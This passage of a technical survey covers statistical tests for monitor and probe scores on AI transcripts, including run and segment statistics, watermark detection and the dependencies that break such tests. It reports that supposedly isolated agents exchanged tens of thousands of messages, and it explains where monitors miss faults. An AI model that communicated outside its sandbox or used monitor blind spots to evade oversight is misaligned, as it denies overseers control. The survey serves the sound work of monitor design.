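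An analyst can check the run calculation without the Poisson approximation. Kreider (2026), in *Runs and Bootstrap Tests For Signal Feature Significance*, builds a larger Markov chain that tracks the length of the current run. Once a run exceeds the chosen length, the chain enters a state it can never leave, and the probability of being in that state at the end of the record is the p-value. For a run of 25 in the transcript, this method and the Poisson formula both give about 3.7%. Kreider estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each mark follows each other mark. If dependence reaches back several tokens, each combination of recent marks needs its own state. With two possible marks, ten tokens of memory would require 1,024 states.

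### A smaller decay rate for segments

The segment test also works with memory, but λ has to change. With independent tokens, λ made the average of exp(λ × score) equal to 1. That average now depends on whether the current token is high or low, so the calculation needs a row for each case. With scores of +1 and −1 and x standing for exp(λ), the entries are:

| Current token | Next token high | Next token low |
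|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6x | 0.4/x |
| Low | 0.1x | 0.9/x |

Each entry is the probability of the next mark multiplied by exp(λ × its score). Grusea and Mercier explain that λ is the positive value for which the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1. The largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the average of exp(λ × sum) eventually grows with each token, so a value of 1 means that the average neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. The condition becomes

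0.6x² − 1.5x + 0.9 = 0

whose solutions are 1 and 1.5. The decay rate therefore falls from ln 4 to ln 1.5, or from 1.39 to 0.41. Each extra point makes a segment only 1.5 times rarer, instead of four times.

Karlin and Dembo (1992) proved in *Limit distributions of maximal segmental score among Markov-dependent partial sums* that the maximal segment score still approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The average score must be negative, as before. Dembo and Karlin (1991) also require in *Strong Limit Theorems of Empirical Distributions for Large Segmental Exceedances* that the chain can return to its starting state while the running total stays positive. The transcript meets this condition because one high can follow another.

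K is found by tracking W, as it was for independent tokens. W leaves zero about once every 15 tokens, and each climb has a chance of about 1.125 × 1.5⁻ʸ of reaching y before it returns to zero, so K is 1.125 / 15 = 0.075. The typical best score rises from about 8 to 22, and the 5% threshold from 10 to 30. Every ordinary transcript would contain about 130 other passages that score as high as the one with 14 highs and 4 lows, which scored 10 and looked significant.

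Throughout the table, 20% of tokens have high scores, and the only difference is how often one high score follows another. The thresholds limit false alarms to 5% of transcripts.

| Chance that a high follows a high | Average run | Run needed | Factor by which each point makes a segment rarer | Segment score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent) | 1.25 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 15 | 2.1 | 17 |
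| 0.6 | 2.5 | 25 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 52 | 1.2 | 64 |

Grusea and Mercier call Karlin and Dembo's result important but very little used, perhaps because its scoring system is more general than usual. They tested the formula on simulated DNA sequences in which each letter depended on the previous one. The formula was accurate for the high scores that matter in a significance test, even for sequences of 100 letters.

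The general scoring system could be useful for telemetry because it can score each pair of neighbouring marks differently. Suppose that 80% of tokens are high during a fault, whatever the previous token was. The log-likelihood ratio for a high after a low is ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, but for a high after another high it is only ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. The second high adds little evidence because highs often follow highs in ordinary text too.

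### Estimating persistence from short records

These thresholds are accurate only if the estimate of how often a high follows a high is accurate. In a long transcript with 20,000 highs, that estimate has a standard error of less than half a percentage point. An agent's record of 30 actions may contain only six highs, too few for a precise estimate. Averaging the estimates from many such records reduces the random error but leaves a bias that researchers overlooked for decades.

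Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, illustrate the bias with three flips of a fair coin. Six of the eight possible sequences have at least one flip that follows a head:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

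The average share is 5/12, even though each flip is independent of the one before. The last two sequences contain half of the flips that follow a head but get only a third of the weight in the average. Pooling the flips that follow a head across all six sequences gives four heads in eight flips, which is the correct 1/2.

The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. For 100 fair flips, the average share of heads after five heads in a row is 0.35. Miller and Sanjurjo applied this finding to a 1985 basketball study in which Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had concluded that the "hot hand" was an illusion. Twenty-six college players took up to 100 shots each. Their average success rate was 3 percentage points higher after three hits in a row than after three misses, which was not a significant difference. But a player with a constant 50% chance of scoring would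 show an average difference of −8 points over 100 shots. After correcting for the bias in each player's record, Miller and Sanjurjo found a difference of +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. They also found significant streaks with a test that shuffled each player's shots, which needed no correction.

In telemetry, this bias would make ordinary high scores look less persistent than they are, so thresholds would be too low. Suppose the true chance that one high score follows another is 0.6, but the analyst estimates 0.5. The test would then require a run of 19 high scores instead of 25, and 56% of ordinary transcripts would trigger an alarm.

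Pooling the counts from all records before dividing largely removes the bias if the records share the same probabilities. If they don't, pooling creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose half of the records have 10% highs, the other half have 30%, and every token is independent. In the pooled data, 25% of highs would be followed by another high, even though only 20% of all tokens are high.

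### Short memory, long memory and changing averages

The Markov example has short memory because the correlation between two tokens halves with each step between them, so tokens ten places apart are almost independent. With short memory, a long record behaves like many nearly separate blocks, and the number of extreme clusters follows a Poisson distribution. The longest run and maximal segment score still grow with the logarithm of n, and the dependence changes only θ, λ and K. Much of the theory of estimation also relies on short memory. For example, according to *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation* (2020), researchers have shown that Ferro and Segers's estimator approaches the true θ when scores more than a fixed distance apart are independent.

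With long memory, correlations fade so slowly that their sum grows without limit. Suppose the correlation falls in proportion to 1/√h, where h is the distance between two scores. Doubling the length of a long window then multiplies the variance of its total by about 2.8, compared with 2 under short memory. No fixed correction to the variance therefore works for every window length, and the formula for the maximal segment score no longer applies. The highest single score can be much less affected. For normally distributed scores, Buriticá and colleagues note that θ is 1 as long as the correlation falls faster than 1/ln h, which 1/√h does. Finding that extreme scores occur alone therefore doesn't indicate that a segment test is safe.

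A changing average can raise the best segment score even more. Suppose 60% of tokens are high in one harmless 5,000-token block of a transcript and about 18% are high elsewhere, which keeps the overall share at 20%. Tokens within each part are independent. Across the whole transcript, a high follows a high 24% of the time, so the dependence between neighbouring tokens looks very weak. A Markov chain fitted to these counts predicts a best segment score of about 9. The actual score is about 1,000, because the average score inside the block is positive.

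One high token is only weak evidence that the text has entered such a block, so these blocks barely affect the persistence estimate. Miller and Sanjurjo similarly note that a single hit in basketball says little about whether a player is in a hot spell. Longer streaks are stronger evidence. In this transcript, the next token is high 24% of the time after one high token, 46% after three and 60% after nine, whereas in the Markov chain the percentage would not depend on the length of the streak.

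A simpler check is to divide ordinary transcripts into blocks of 1,000 tokens and calculate the variance of the number of highs per block. The variance would be 160 for independent tokens and about 480 for the chain in which a high follows a high 60% of the time. For the transcript with the unusual block, it would be about 8,600. If the variance per token keeps rising as the blocks get longer, the record has long memory or a changing average, and it is often impossible to tell which from a single finite record. The thesis *Statistical analysis of clusters of extreme events* warns that existing estimators of θ for single sequences require a process whose behaviour does not change over time and whose distant extremes are nearly independent.

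## Watermarked passages: a test whose reference distribution is known

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that software adds to a language model's text during generation. Anyone with the secret key can test for it, even in a single passage of a longer document. The tester does not have to estimate how ordinary scores behave, because the watermark's designer determines that in advance. Watermark detection is therefore the clearest worked example of testing stretches of language-model output.

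### Scores from a secret key

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that makes the model more likely to pick tokens designated as green. Before the model picks each token, a hash function combines a secret key with the previous h tokens to produce a number that looks random. This number determines which tokens are green at that position, typically a quarter of the vocabulary. The detector repeats the calculation and counts the green tokens, using the key but not the model. When a quarter of the vocabulary is green, each token in unmarked text has a 25% chance of being green.

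The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed another watermark. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has implemented it internally. The software uses the key and the previous tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a random number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Averaged over all keys, each token still appears with its original probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have high r. The detector scores each token in the text as −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, these scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. In watermarked text, when the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the chosen token's score averages 1.5.

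### Independent scores from dependent words

Watermark scores are independent of one another under two assumptions that Li and colleagues state, even though words in ordinary text depend heavily on one another ("York" is far more likely after "New", for example). The assumptions are that the hash function's outputs behave like fresh random draws, unrelated to the preceding text, and that a writer without the key picks each token independently of those draws. The next token's score then has the same distribution whatever came before it and however predictable the token is, so it is independent of all the earlier scores.

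Statisticians call such a score a pivotal statistic. It uses less information than the best possible test, which would also use the probability the model gave each token. Those probabilities depend on the prompt, which the detector usually does not have.

Independence gives exact p-values. For a text of T tokens, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least s green tokens is

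Σ C(T, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)^(T−k), summed over k from s to T

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from T. The sum of Aaronson's scores follows a gamma distribution, and the chance that it reaches s is

exp(−s) Σ sᵏ/k!, summed over k from 0 to T − 1

An unmarked text of 256 tokens has 64 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9. A text of that length with 100 green tokens has a binomial p-value of 5 in 10 million. Many detectors instead compute the z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average, and look up its p-value in the normal distribution. For this text, the z-score is 5.2 and the normal p-value is 1 in 10 million, five times too small. At the same z-score, the normal p-value for Aaronson's scores is about ten times too small.

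### Finding a marked passage

When only part of a document is watermarked, the unmarked text lowers the overall score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore propose WinMax, a scan statistic that searches every contiguous span of tokens for the highest z-score. A document of 2,500 tokens has about three million such spans, so the highest z-score must be corrected for the number of spans searched. The z-score also overstates the evidence from short spans. Nine green tokens in a row have a z-score of 5.2, the same as 100 green tokens out of 256, but their local p-value is about eight times as large.

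Another approach models the passage as a temporary rise in the average score, from μ₀ before the passage to at least μ₀ + d inside it, then back to μ₀. Statisticians call this pattern an epidemic change-point, because Levin and Kline introduced it in 1985 for epidemiology. The average inside the passage can vary, because a watermark can hardly affect a token that the model is almost certain to pick. In a sample of about 5,000 predictions by ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, Li and colleagues found that the most likely token had a probability of at least 99.9% in 19% of cases.

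*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar, 2025) uses this model in an algorithm called WISER. To locate a single passage, WISER subtracts μ₀ and a small buffer b from every score, then looks for the interval whose removal leaves the lowest total in the rest of the document. Because the whole document's total is fixed, this interval is also the segment with the highest total, so the running total W from the segment test can find it in one pass. The buffer makes ordinary scores negative on average, as that test requires, and it must be less than half of d.

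With a known distribution, the analyst can also calculate how high the best segment should score by chance. Suppose marked tokens average 1.5 under Aaronson's scheme and the buffer is 0.2, so the analyst subtracts 1.2 from each score. The equation for the decay rate becomes

exp(−1.2λ)/(1 − λ) = 1

which gives a λ of 0.31, and K is 0.038. About 5% of unmarked documents of 2,500 tokens would contain a segment scoring 24 or more. A marked passage gains 0.3 per token on average, so it typically needs about 80 tokens to reach that score.

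### How WISER handles several passages

A document may contain several marked passages, and the analyst rarely knows how many. Bonnerjee and colleagues searched documents with five marked passages for the 20 best segments, then tested each segment using a standard procedure meant to limit the share of false findings. For one model, only 26% of the segments that survived the test overlapped a real passage. Together with the share of real passages found, this figure implies that about 19 of the 20 segments survived. The test could discard almost none of them because it ignored the fact that the search had already selected segments for their high totals.

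WISER removes unpromising parts of the document before it searches:

1. It divides the document into blocks of about √n tokens, or 50 for a document of 2,500, and adds up the scores in each.
2. It keeps the blocks whose totals exceed a threshold. In the experiments, the threshold gives an unmarked document a 5% chance of having any block above it, so the correction for searching many blocks comes first.
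3. It joins neighbouring blocks and discards groups that are too short to be credible.
4. It extends each remaining group slightly, estimates the rise in the average score, and searches near the two ends for the best start and finish.

The algorithm assumes that scores outside the marked passages are independent with a known distribution, and that the average score inside them is higher by at least some fixed amount. The passages and the gaps between them must also be long enough for the blocks to separate them. In simulations with three passages, the chance of finding all three rose sharply from near zero to near one as the gaps reached about √n tokens.

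*Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2024) tested WISER's forerunner, SeedBS-NOT, on texts of 500 tokens. SeedBS-NOT calculates a p-value for a window of about 20 tokens around each position by comparing the window's score under the real key with its scores under randomly drawn keys. It then looks for places where the distribution of p-values changes. The windows overlap, so the p-values are dependent even though the scores are not, and the method resamples whole blocks of 20 consecutive p-values to judge whether a change is significant. It treats the start and end of a passage as two unrelated changes, whereas the epidemic model requires them to be paired.

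Bonnerjee and colleagues compared the methods on documents of 2,500 tokens, each with five marked passages of 100 to 300 tokens. They used 200 news prompts and six language models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the six models for Aaronson's watermark. Overlap is the number of tokens in both the true and the reported passages, divided by the number in either.

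| Method | Overlap | Reported passages that overlap a real one |
|---|---|---|
| WISER | 0.94–0.97 | 99–100% |
| Best segments, with the number of passages known | 0.94–0.98 | 99–100% |
| Aligator | 0.65–0.87 | 15–54% |
| WaterSeeker | 0.47–0.52 | 81–85% |
| SeedBS-NOT | 0.38–0.46 | 81–85% |

WISER does almost as well as a search that is given the number of passages to find. Its advantage over SeedBS-NOT depends on the measure. On the Rand index, which checks whether pairs of tokens belong to the same segment, SeedBS-NOT scores 0.94 to 0.98 and WISER scores 0.99 to 1.00. Bonnerjee and colleagues argue that this index is too lenient because a method can get credit for a marked passage it missed entirely.

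WISER was also the fastest method in the timing test, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the document. It was less accurate on shorter texts. With 500 tokens and two marked passages, the overlap was 0.88 to 0.93 for Aaronson's watermark and 0.74 to 0.78 for green lists. All the documents in these comparisons contained marked passages, so the results measure how well WISER locates a watermark but don't measure how often it raises an alarm on unmarked text.

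### A million tests on unmarked text

If a sequence of tokens repeats, the hash function produces the same number, so the sequence receives the same score and the scores are no longer independent.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters. Earlier studies had checked their false alarm rates on only about 500 unmarked texts. Even if none of 500 texts triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, 600 times a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages, each with ten different keys, which gave a million results for each type of watermark and each context length h (the number of previous tokens that go into the hash function).

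Z-scores produced many more false alarms than the theory predicted. Longer contexts helped because longer sequences repeat less often, but reliable p-values would have required contexts of well over eight tokens. Replacing the normal approximation with the exact binomial and gamma formulas reduced the excess false alarms but did not eliminate them.

The green-list test with a context of two tokens gave a p-value of 10⁻²¹ for an ordinary text, an encyclopedia entry about a genus of insects followed by a long string of line breaks. Suppose that such a string accounts for 100 of 256 tokens. Each line break follows two others, so all 100 have the same colour, and for one key in four that colour is green. If the usual quarter of the other 156 tokens are also green, the total is 139, which has a p-value of about 10⁻²³ under the binomial formula. About a quarter of all keys would therefore produce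 a result that is practically impossible under the formula. Repetition leaves the average number of green tokens at 64 but raises the standard deviation from 6.9 to 44.

Repetition causes an even more direct problem in a search for passages, because a string of identical scores is an interval with a raised or lowered average. For Aaronson's watermark, a block of 50 tokens needs an average score of about 1.5 to pass WISER's first threshold in a document of 2,500 tokens. An ordinary block passes about 0.1% of the time. A block of one repeated sequence would pass about 22% of the time if the detector counted every repeat.

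Fernandez and colleagues solved the problem by scoring each sequence of h context tokens plus the current token only once. They also tried skipping every token whose context had appeared before, but this discards more text and makes real watermarks harder to detect. When they scored each sequence once and used the exact formulas, the observed false alarm rates matched the theoretical ones, except that with no context (h = 0) there were still slightly more false alarms than predicted.

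The exception may be due to the small number of keys. With no context, one green list applies to every position in every text, so if a few very common words happen to be green, scores rise throughout the collection. The theoretical rate is an average over all possible keys, and ten may be too few to get close to it. An operator who uses a single key could face the same problem.

A million results are also too few to confirm the most extreme p-values. At a nominal rate of 1 in a million, the theory predicts only one false alarm, so the agreement is much better evidence for rates around 1 in 100,000, where it predicts ten. The results are not fully independent, because each passage appears ten times.

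### What carries over to other telemetry

An analyst can run the same check on any p-value by calculating it for many ordinary records that were not used to build the test. With 10,000 independent records, a nominal rate of 1% should produce about 100 false alarms, give or take 20. The check reveals errors in the reference model even if the analyst has not thought of their cause. Fernandez and colleagues, for example, could see from the p-values alone that something was wrong with the z-scores.

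Removing duplicates also works for probe scores, but less completely. If every transcript opens with the same standard instructions, a probe gives those tokens the same scores each time, and the analyst should count them once. A phrase repeated elsewhere has a different context each time, so its scores are usually similar rather than identical. Deleting exact copies would leave much of the dependence between these scores in place.

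The guarantee does not apply to probe scores, because they have no secret key. A watermark analyst can keep the text fixed, draw 999 new keys at random and score the text again with each, much as Li, Li and Zhang do for their windows. If the text is unmarked, the real key is one more random draw, so its score has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the highest, ignoring ties. This holds even for a page of line breaks, because the text has the same repetition whichever key is used to score it.

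A probe, by contrast, responds to the content of the text. A harmless discussion of a subject close to the probe's target could therefore score high throughout, and no formula gives the probability of this happening in advance.

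## Which independence assumptions fail in learned systems

Unlike watermark scores in ordinary text, probe scores are affected by how a language model generates text, what its users ask for and how a company runs it. All of these can make scores dependent when a simple reference model assumes they are independent. Most of these dependencies cause false alarms, but a few make a test too conservative.

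### Loops in generated text

The coin-tossing model assumes that one high token does not affect the next. But a language model generates each token based on all the text so far, including its own output. If that output contains a repeated phrase, the model becomes more likely to repeat the phrase again. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured this in sentences that researchers repeated by hand and in loops that a model generated. In one generated loop, the probability of the token "located" rose with almost every repetition.

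*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found a similar effect in models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted the word, the more often the model repeated it.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are especially prone to loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable next token, 30% of responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B looped, compared with 4% from QwQ-32B, its larger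 teacher model. The smaller model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random.

The number of long runs in ordinary transcripts may depend on the sampling temperature and the difficulty of the task, neither of which is a sign of misbehaviour. A threshold set on easy tasks at a high temperature could produce many more false alarms on hard tasks at a low temperature.

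Feedback from earlier output is only one cause of correlated errors. Pipis and colleagues also trained a small model on a maze-like task in which it kept returning to a junction with five equally good exits. From one visit to the next, the model's most probable exit stayed the same 80% of the time and its second most probable exit 60% of the time. If its errors were independent, both figures would be about 20%. The model never took its second choice, so its past moves cannot fully explain why that choice persisted. Pipis and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tend to make errors that are correlated over time.

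In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations for the same token in successive repetitions of a loop and found that they became almost identical. A linear probe computes its score directly from the activations, so it should give nearly the same scores in every repetition.

Suppose a model repeats a harmless five-token phrase 20 times, and three of the five tokens score high. If high-scoring tokens count as +1 and the others as −1, each repetition adds 1 to the running total, so the loop scores at least 20. The formula for independent tokens gives a score of 20 a p-value of about 4 in 100 million. But a five-token phrase has three or more high-scoring tokens by chance about 6% of the time, so about 6% of harmless loops of this length would score at least 20.

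How often this matters depends on how often models loop. Duan and colleagues tested 32 model configurations, including commercial models from 2025 such as Claude Opus 4.1. On 30 competition problems, zero to three of each model's responses looped. On 700 tasks designed to cause loops, the rate ranged from 5% to 62%. The rate in ordinary use is probably much closer to the first result. But even if only 1% of responses looped, those loops could cause more false alarms than a run test's nominal rate of one in a million would predict.

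Removing exact copies solved the problem for watermarks but would help less here. Duan and colleagues found that before a model repeats itself word for word, it often repeats the same idea in different words.

A Markov chain does not capture this behaviour either, because it gives a fixed probability that one high follows another. Suppose that after k highs in a row, the next token is high with probability (k + 2)/(k + 4). This is 60% after one high and 90% after sixteen. The chance that a run lasts for at least m tokens is then

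12 / ((m + 2)(m + 3))

A Markov chain can set the threshold for an unusual run far too low if runs become more likely to continue the longer they last. Consider an invented example of such data, in which 20% of the tokens in a 100,000-token transcript are high and the average run of high tokens is four tokens long. The transcript has about 5,000 runs, and a high token is followed by another 75% of the time. A Markov chain with that persistence requires a run of 41 tokens for a 5% false alarm rate, but an ordinary transcript of this kind would contain about 32 runs at least that long. The correct threshold is about 1,080 tokens.

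Loops can also make a test too cautious. Repeated tokens add few new chances for an extreme value, so a test of the highest single score that assumes independence would set its threshold slightly too high. Duan and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty about the next token falls towards zero once a loop begins. Every token in the loop would then get a low score, so a monitor that treats improbable tokens as suspicious would probably miss the loop.

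Calibrating on human writing would underestimate repetition in text from language models. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) measured how much a standard compression program could shrink texts, which depends on how repetitive they are. Text from language models became more compressible as documents got longer, but human text did not.

### Bursts of related words

Even without loops, words in a text tend to cluster. If a news story has probability p of mentioning Noriega once, independence implies a probability of p² for two mentions. Church (2000) found in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* that the probability is closer to p/2, because a document that mentions a name once has about an even chance of mentioning it again.

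Assuming independence would greatly underestimate false alarms from a monitor that flags any transcript with two mentions of a suspicious term. If one ordinary transcript in 1,000 mentions the term, independence implies one false alarm per million transcripts, while Church's rule implies 500.

Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond Word Frequency*, studied the gaps between successive uses of the same word in online discussion groups and other texts. They found that a Weibull distribution fits the gaps well:

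P(gap > t) = exp(−(t/c)^β)

Here c sets the scale, and *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora* interprets β as a measure of how bursty a word is. Independence corresponds to a β of 1, and a β below 1 means there are more short gaps and more long ones than independence would produce. If a word appears every 20 tokens on average, about 10% of its gaps would be two tokens or shorter under independence, and 0.7% would be longer than 100. With a β of 0.5, these figures rise to 36% and 4%.

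A probe usually responds to a subject rather than a particular word. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) studied something closer to this in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*. They represented each word in 28 literary and scientific texts by a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and found the 20 directions along which each text varied most. For each direction, they marked the 5% of words with the highest scores. A linear probe works in much the same way, but it uses a model's activations, which also depend on each word's context.

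If the marks were independent, the ratio of the standard deviation of the gaps between marked words to the average gap would be 0.975. For one direction, whose highest-scoring words in *War and Peace* describe physical action, the ratio was 2.02. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.973. Shuffling keeps every word and every score, so word order must account for the difference.

All 560 combinations of text and direction were burstier than their shuffled versions, but by varying amounts. In *Great Expectations*, the highest ratio was only 1.25. A threshold based on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another, even if the same share of tokens is high in both.

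Degli Esposti and Montemurro also rearranged the words so that their frequency ranks kept their original long-range correlation. For the direction in *War and Peace*, this gave a ratio of only 0.988, so matching one overall measure of correlation is not enough to reproduce the bursts.

Bursts cause too many false alarms in any test that looks for a concentration of high values, such as a fixed-window test or a test of the highest-scoring segment.

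Regular spacing has the opposite effect, making a window test that assumes independence too cautious, so it could overlook a small rise. If every fifth token is high, any window of 50 tokens contains exactly 10 highs, whereas the count for independent tokens at the same rate has a standard deviation of 2.8. Formatted text might produce such patterns. In *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language*, Ou, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for regular cycles in surprisal, a score that is higher for tokens a language model considers less likely, and found a cycle of about 53 tokens in a page of television listings.

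It is less clear how common such cycles are. Ou and colleagues compared the strongest cycle in each document with the strongest in 100 shuffled copies, using a 90% confidence level. About 15% of documents passed, but about 10% would pass by chance. Shuffling also removes bursts and gradual trends, so some documents may have passed because they contained those rather than cycles. About two thirds of the documents that passed also passed a second check, which should have removed some of the false positives.

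### A context that grows with the transcript

Many tests also assume that scores have the same statistical properties throughout a transcript. This assumption can fail because a model computes each token's activations from the tokens before it, and the amount of earlier text grows as the transcript continues.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation in a token's activations could be reproduced by a weighted combination of earlier tokens' activations in two language models. With 500 earlier tokens, the figure reached 80%.

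The calculation uses the token's own activations to choose the weights, so the result does not mean that 80% of the variation is predictable in advance. Combining so many earlier tokens also produces some agreement by chance. If activations were lists of 4,000 random numbers, combining 500 unrelated lists would reproduce about an eighth of the variation in another list, which is still far below the measured 80%.

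Lubana and colleagues also found that the correlation between tokens a given distance apart depended on their position in the text, and that activations further into the text took more independent quantities to describe. Neither result appeared in artificial data whose statistical behaviour stayed constant.

A probe reads only one direction in the activations, so its scores may drift much less than the activations as a whole. But even modest drift is a problem. Suppose the share of high tokens rises steadily from 15% at the start of a transcript to 25% at the end, averaging 20%, and tokens are otherwise independent. A segment test with a threshold of 10 would have a false alarm rate of 11% instead of 4%, and nearly three quarters of the unusual segments would be in the last quarter of the transcript. Early in the transcript, the same threshold would be higher than necessary and could miss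 real faults.

A test for lasting change would do much worse. The second half of the transcript would have about 2,500 more highs than the first, a difference of almost 20 standard deviations. Every ordinary transcript would look as if the system had changed partway through.

### Transcripts that share a prompt or a user

Many transcripts begin with the same instructions, follow the same template or come from the same user, so their scores can be related. Someone who works on virology, for example, might produce high scores on a biological-weapons probe every day for months. Analysts often treat transcripts as independent trials, even when they know that the tokens within each one are related.

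Researchers who evaluate language models face the same problem when several results come from one question. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that clustered standard errors, which allow for related results, can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. If results come in groups of m and any two results in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than independence predicts by a factor of

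1 + (m − 1)ρ

A standard error three times as large means a variance nine times as large. That requires a correlation of 0.42 between transcripts from the same template if each template has 20 transcripts, but only 0.04 if each has 200.

If the analyst ignores the grouping, small differences between two collections of transcripts look significant. If the true standard error were three times the assumed one, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time would give them 51% of the time.

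Alarms from grouped transcripts can also look like independent evidence when they aren't. Suppose 100 transcripts share a template, and each has a 4% chance of a false alarm. If the transcripts were independent, the chance of ten or more alarms would be below 1%. But if the shared text alone determines whether the alarm goes off, either all 100 transcripts trigger it or none do. The average number of alarms is still four, but 4% of such templates would produce 100 alarms, which could easily look like overwhelming evidence.

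But the chance of at least one alarm falls from 98% to 4%, so a Bonferroni correction for 100 separate searches would be much too strict. Shared templates can cause too many or too few alarms, depending on whether the analyst counts the alarms or looks only for the most extreme transcript.

### Shared weights and correlated errors

To reduce false alarms, a company might require two monitors to agree before it acts. If each wrongly flags 1% of ordinary transcripts and their errors are independent, both will flag one in 10,000 ordinary transcripts. If half of each monitor's false alarms are on the same transcripts, both will flag one in 200, which is 50 times as many.

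*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This restriction prevents two accurate models from looking similar just because they are usually right. Errors were substantially more correlated between models that were accurate, came from the same developer, or used the same base architecture.

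The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models might choose the same one without sharing a flaw. The reason matters little to someone combining monitors, because the errors coincide either way. But monitors rate transcripts instead of answering multiple-choice questions, so the size of the correlation may differ.

These findings suggest that a company gains least from a second monitor when it uses two of its own best models. Correlated errors would also make both monitors more likely to miss the same fault. A monitor built on the same model as the system it checks may also miss that system's mistakes.

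Even a single monitor's errors can be correlated across all the transcripts it scores. A probe applies the same learned weights to every transcript, so if it scores legal language too high, it will do so in every legal document. Scoring more legal documents will not average out the error.

### Requests processed in the same batch

On a shared server, a transcript's scores can depend on how many other people are using the service, as well as on the transcript's own text and the model.

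LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes this to batching. A server combines requests from different users into batches to save time, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums into parts. Because computers round the result of each addition, dividing a sum differently can change the total. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers in a large batch and a small one.

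In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main cause of varying outputs. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish their calculations in an unpredictable order. Batch size changes with the number of users, which is unpredictable. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, and identical outputs once the software's calculations no longer depended on batch size. Morph sells code-editing models, and its page does not describe an experiment in detail.

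Rounding differences probably have only a tiny effect on the probe score of an existing text, which matters only if the score is very close to a threshold. The effect can be much larger while a model is generating text. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may be different.

An analyst who reruns a prompt and does not find the suspicious stretch has learned little about the original transcript. Batch effects could also make calibration scores differ systematically from live scores if the analyst scores the calibration set in large batches but the live system uses small ones. But there is no obvious reason for the scores to move in one direction, and none of these sources measures the effect on a false alarm rate.

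### Model updates

Thresholds also depend on the model staying the same. An update can change what the model writes, and it can change the activations even for identical text. The probe's weights were fitted to the old activations, so the same sentence may receive a different score.

The effect on a segment test can be large. In the earlier example, a rise in the share of high tokens from 20% to 25% made false alarms about ten times as common. A fall to 15% would reduce the false alarm rate from 4% to about 0.2% but would also hide weaker faults. Either change would affect every transcript from the day of the update, so alarms in thousands of transcripts could have a single cause. A test for lasting change would correctly detect the shift but could not distinguish a harmless update from a dangerous one. More generally, training a model on a monitor's score changes the distribution of that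 score.

### Agents that exchange messages

Companies often run many copies of an agent at the same time, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The resulting transcripts are not separate trials if the agents communicate with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

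Even weak correlations matter when there are so many agents. If the scores of every pair of agents had a correlation of 0.01, the average over 1,200 agents would be about as precise as an average over 92 independent ones. Adding more agents could never make it as precise as an average over 100 independent ones. A test that pooled the scores as if they were independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 3.6 and raise far too many false alarms.

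A test that compares each agent with the others can miss a fault that spreads through messages, because the fault also raises the others' scores and no single agent stands out. Checking the share of high scores or the length of runs within each transcript would not reveal the problem, because the dependence is between transcripts.

### Direction of each error

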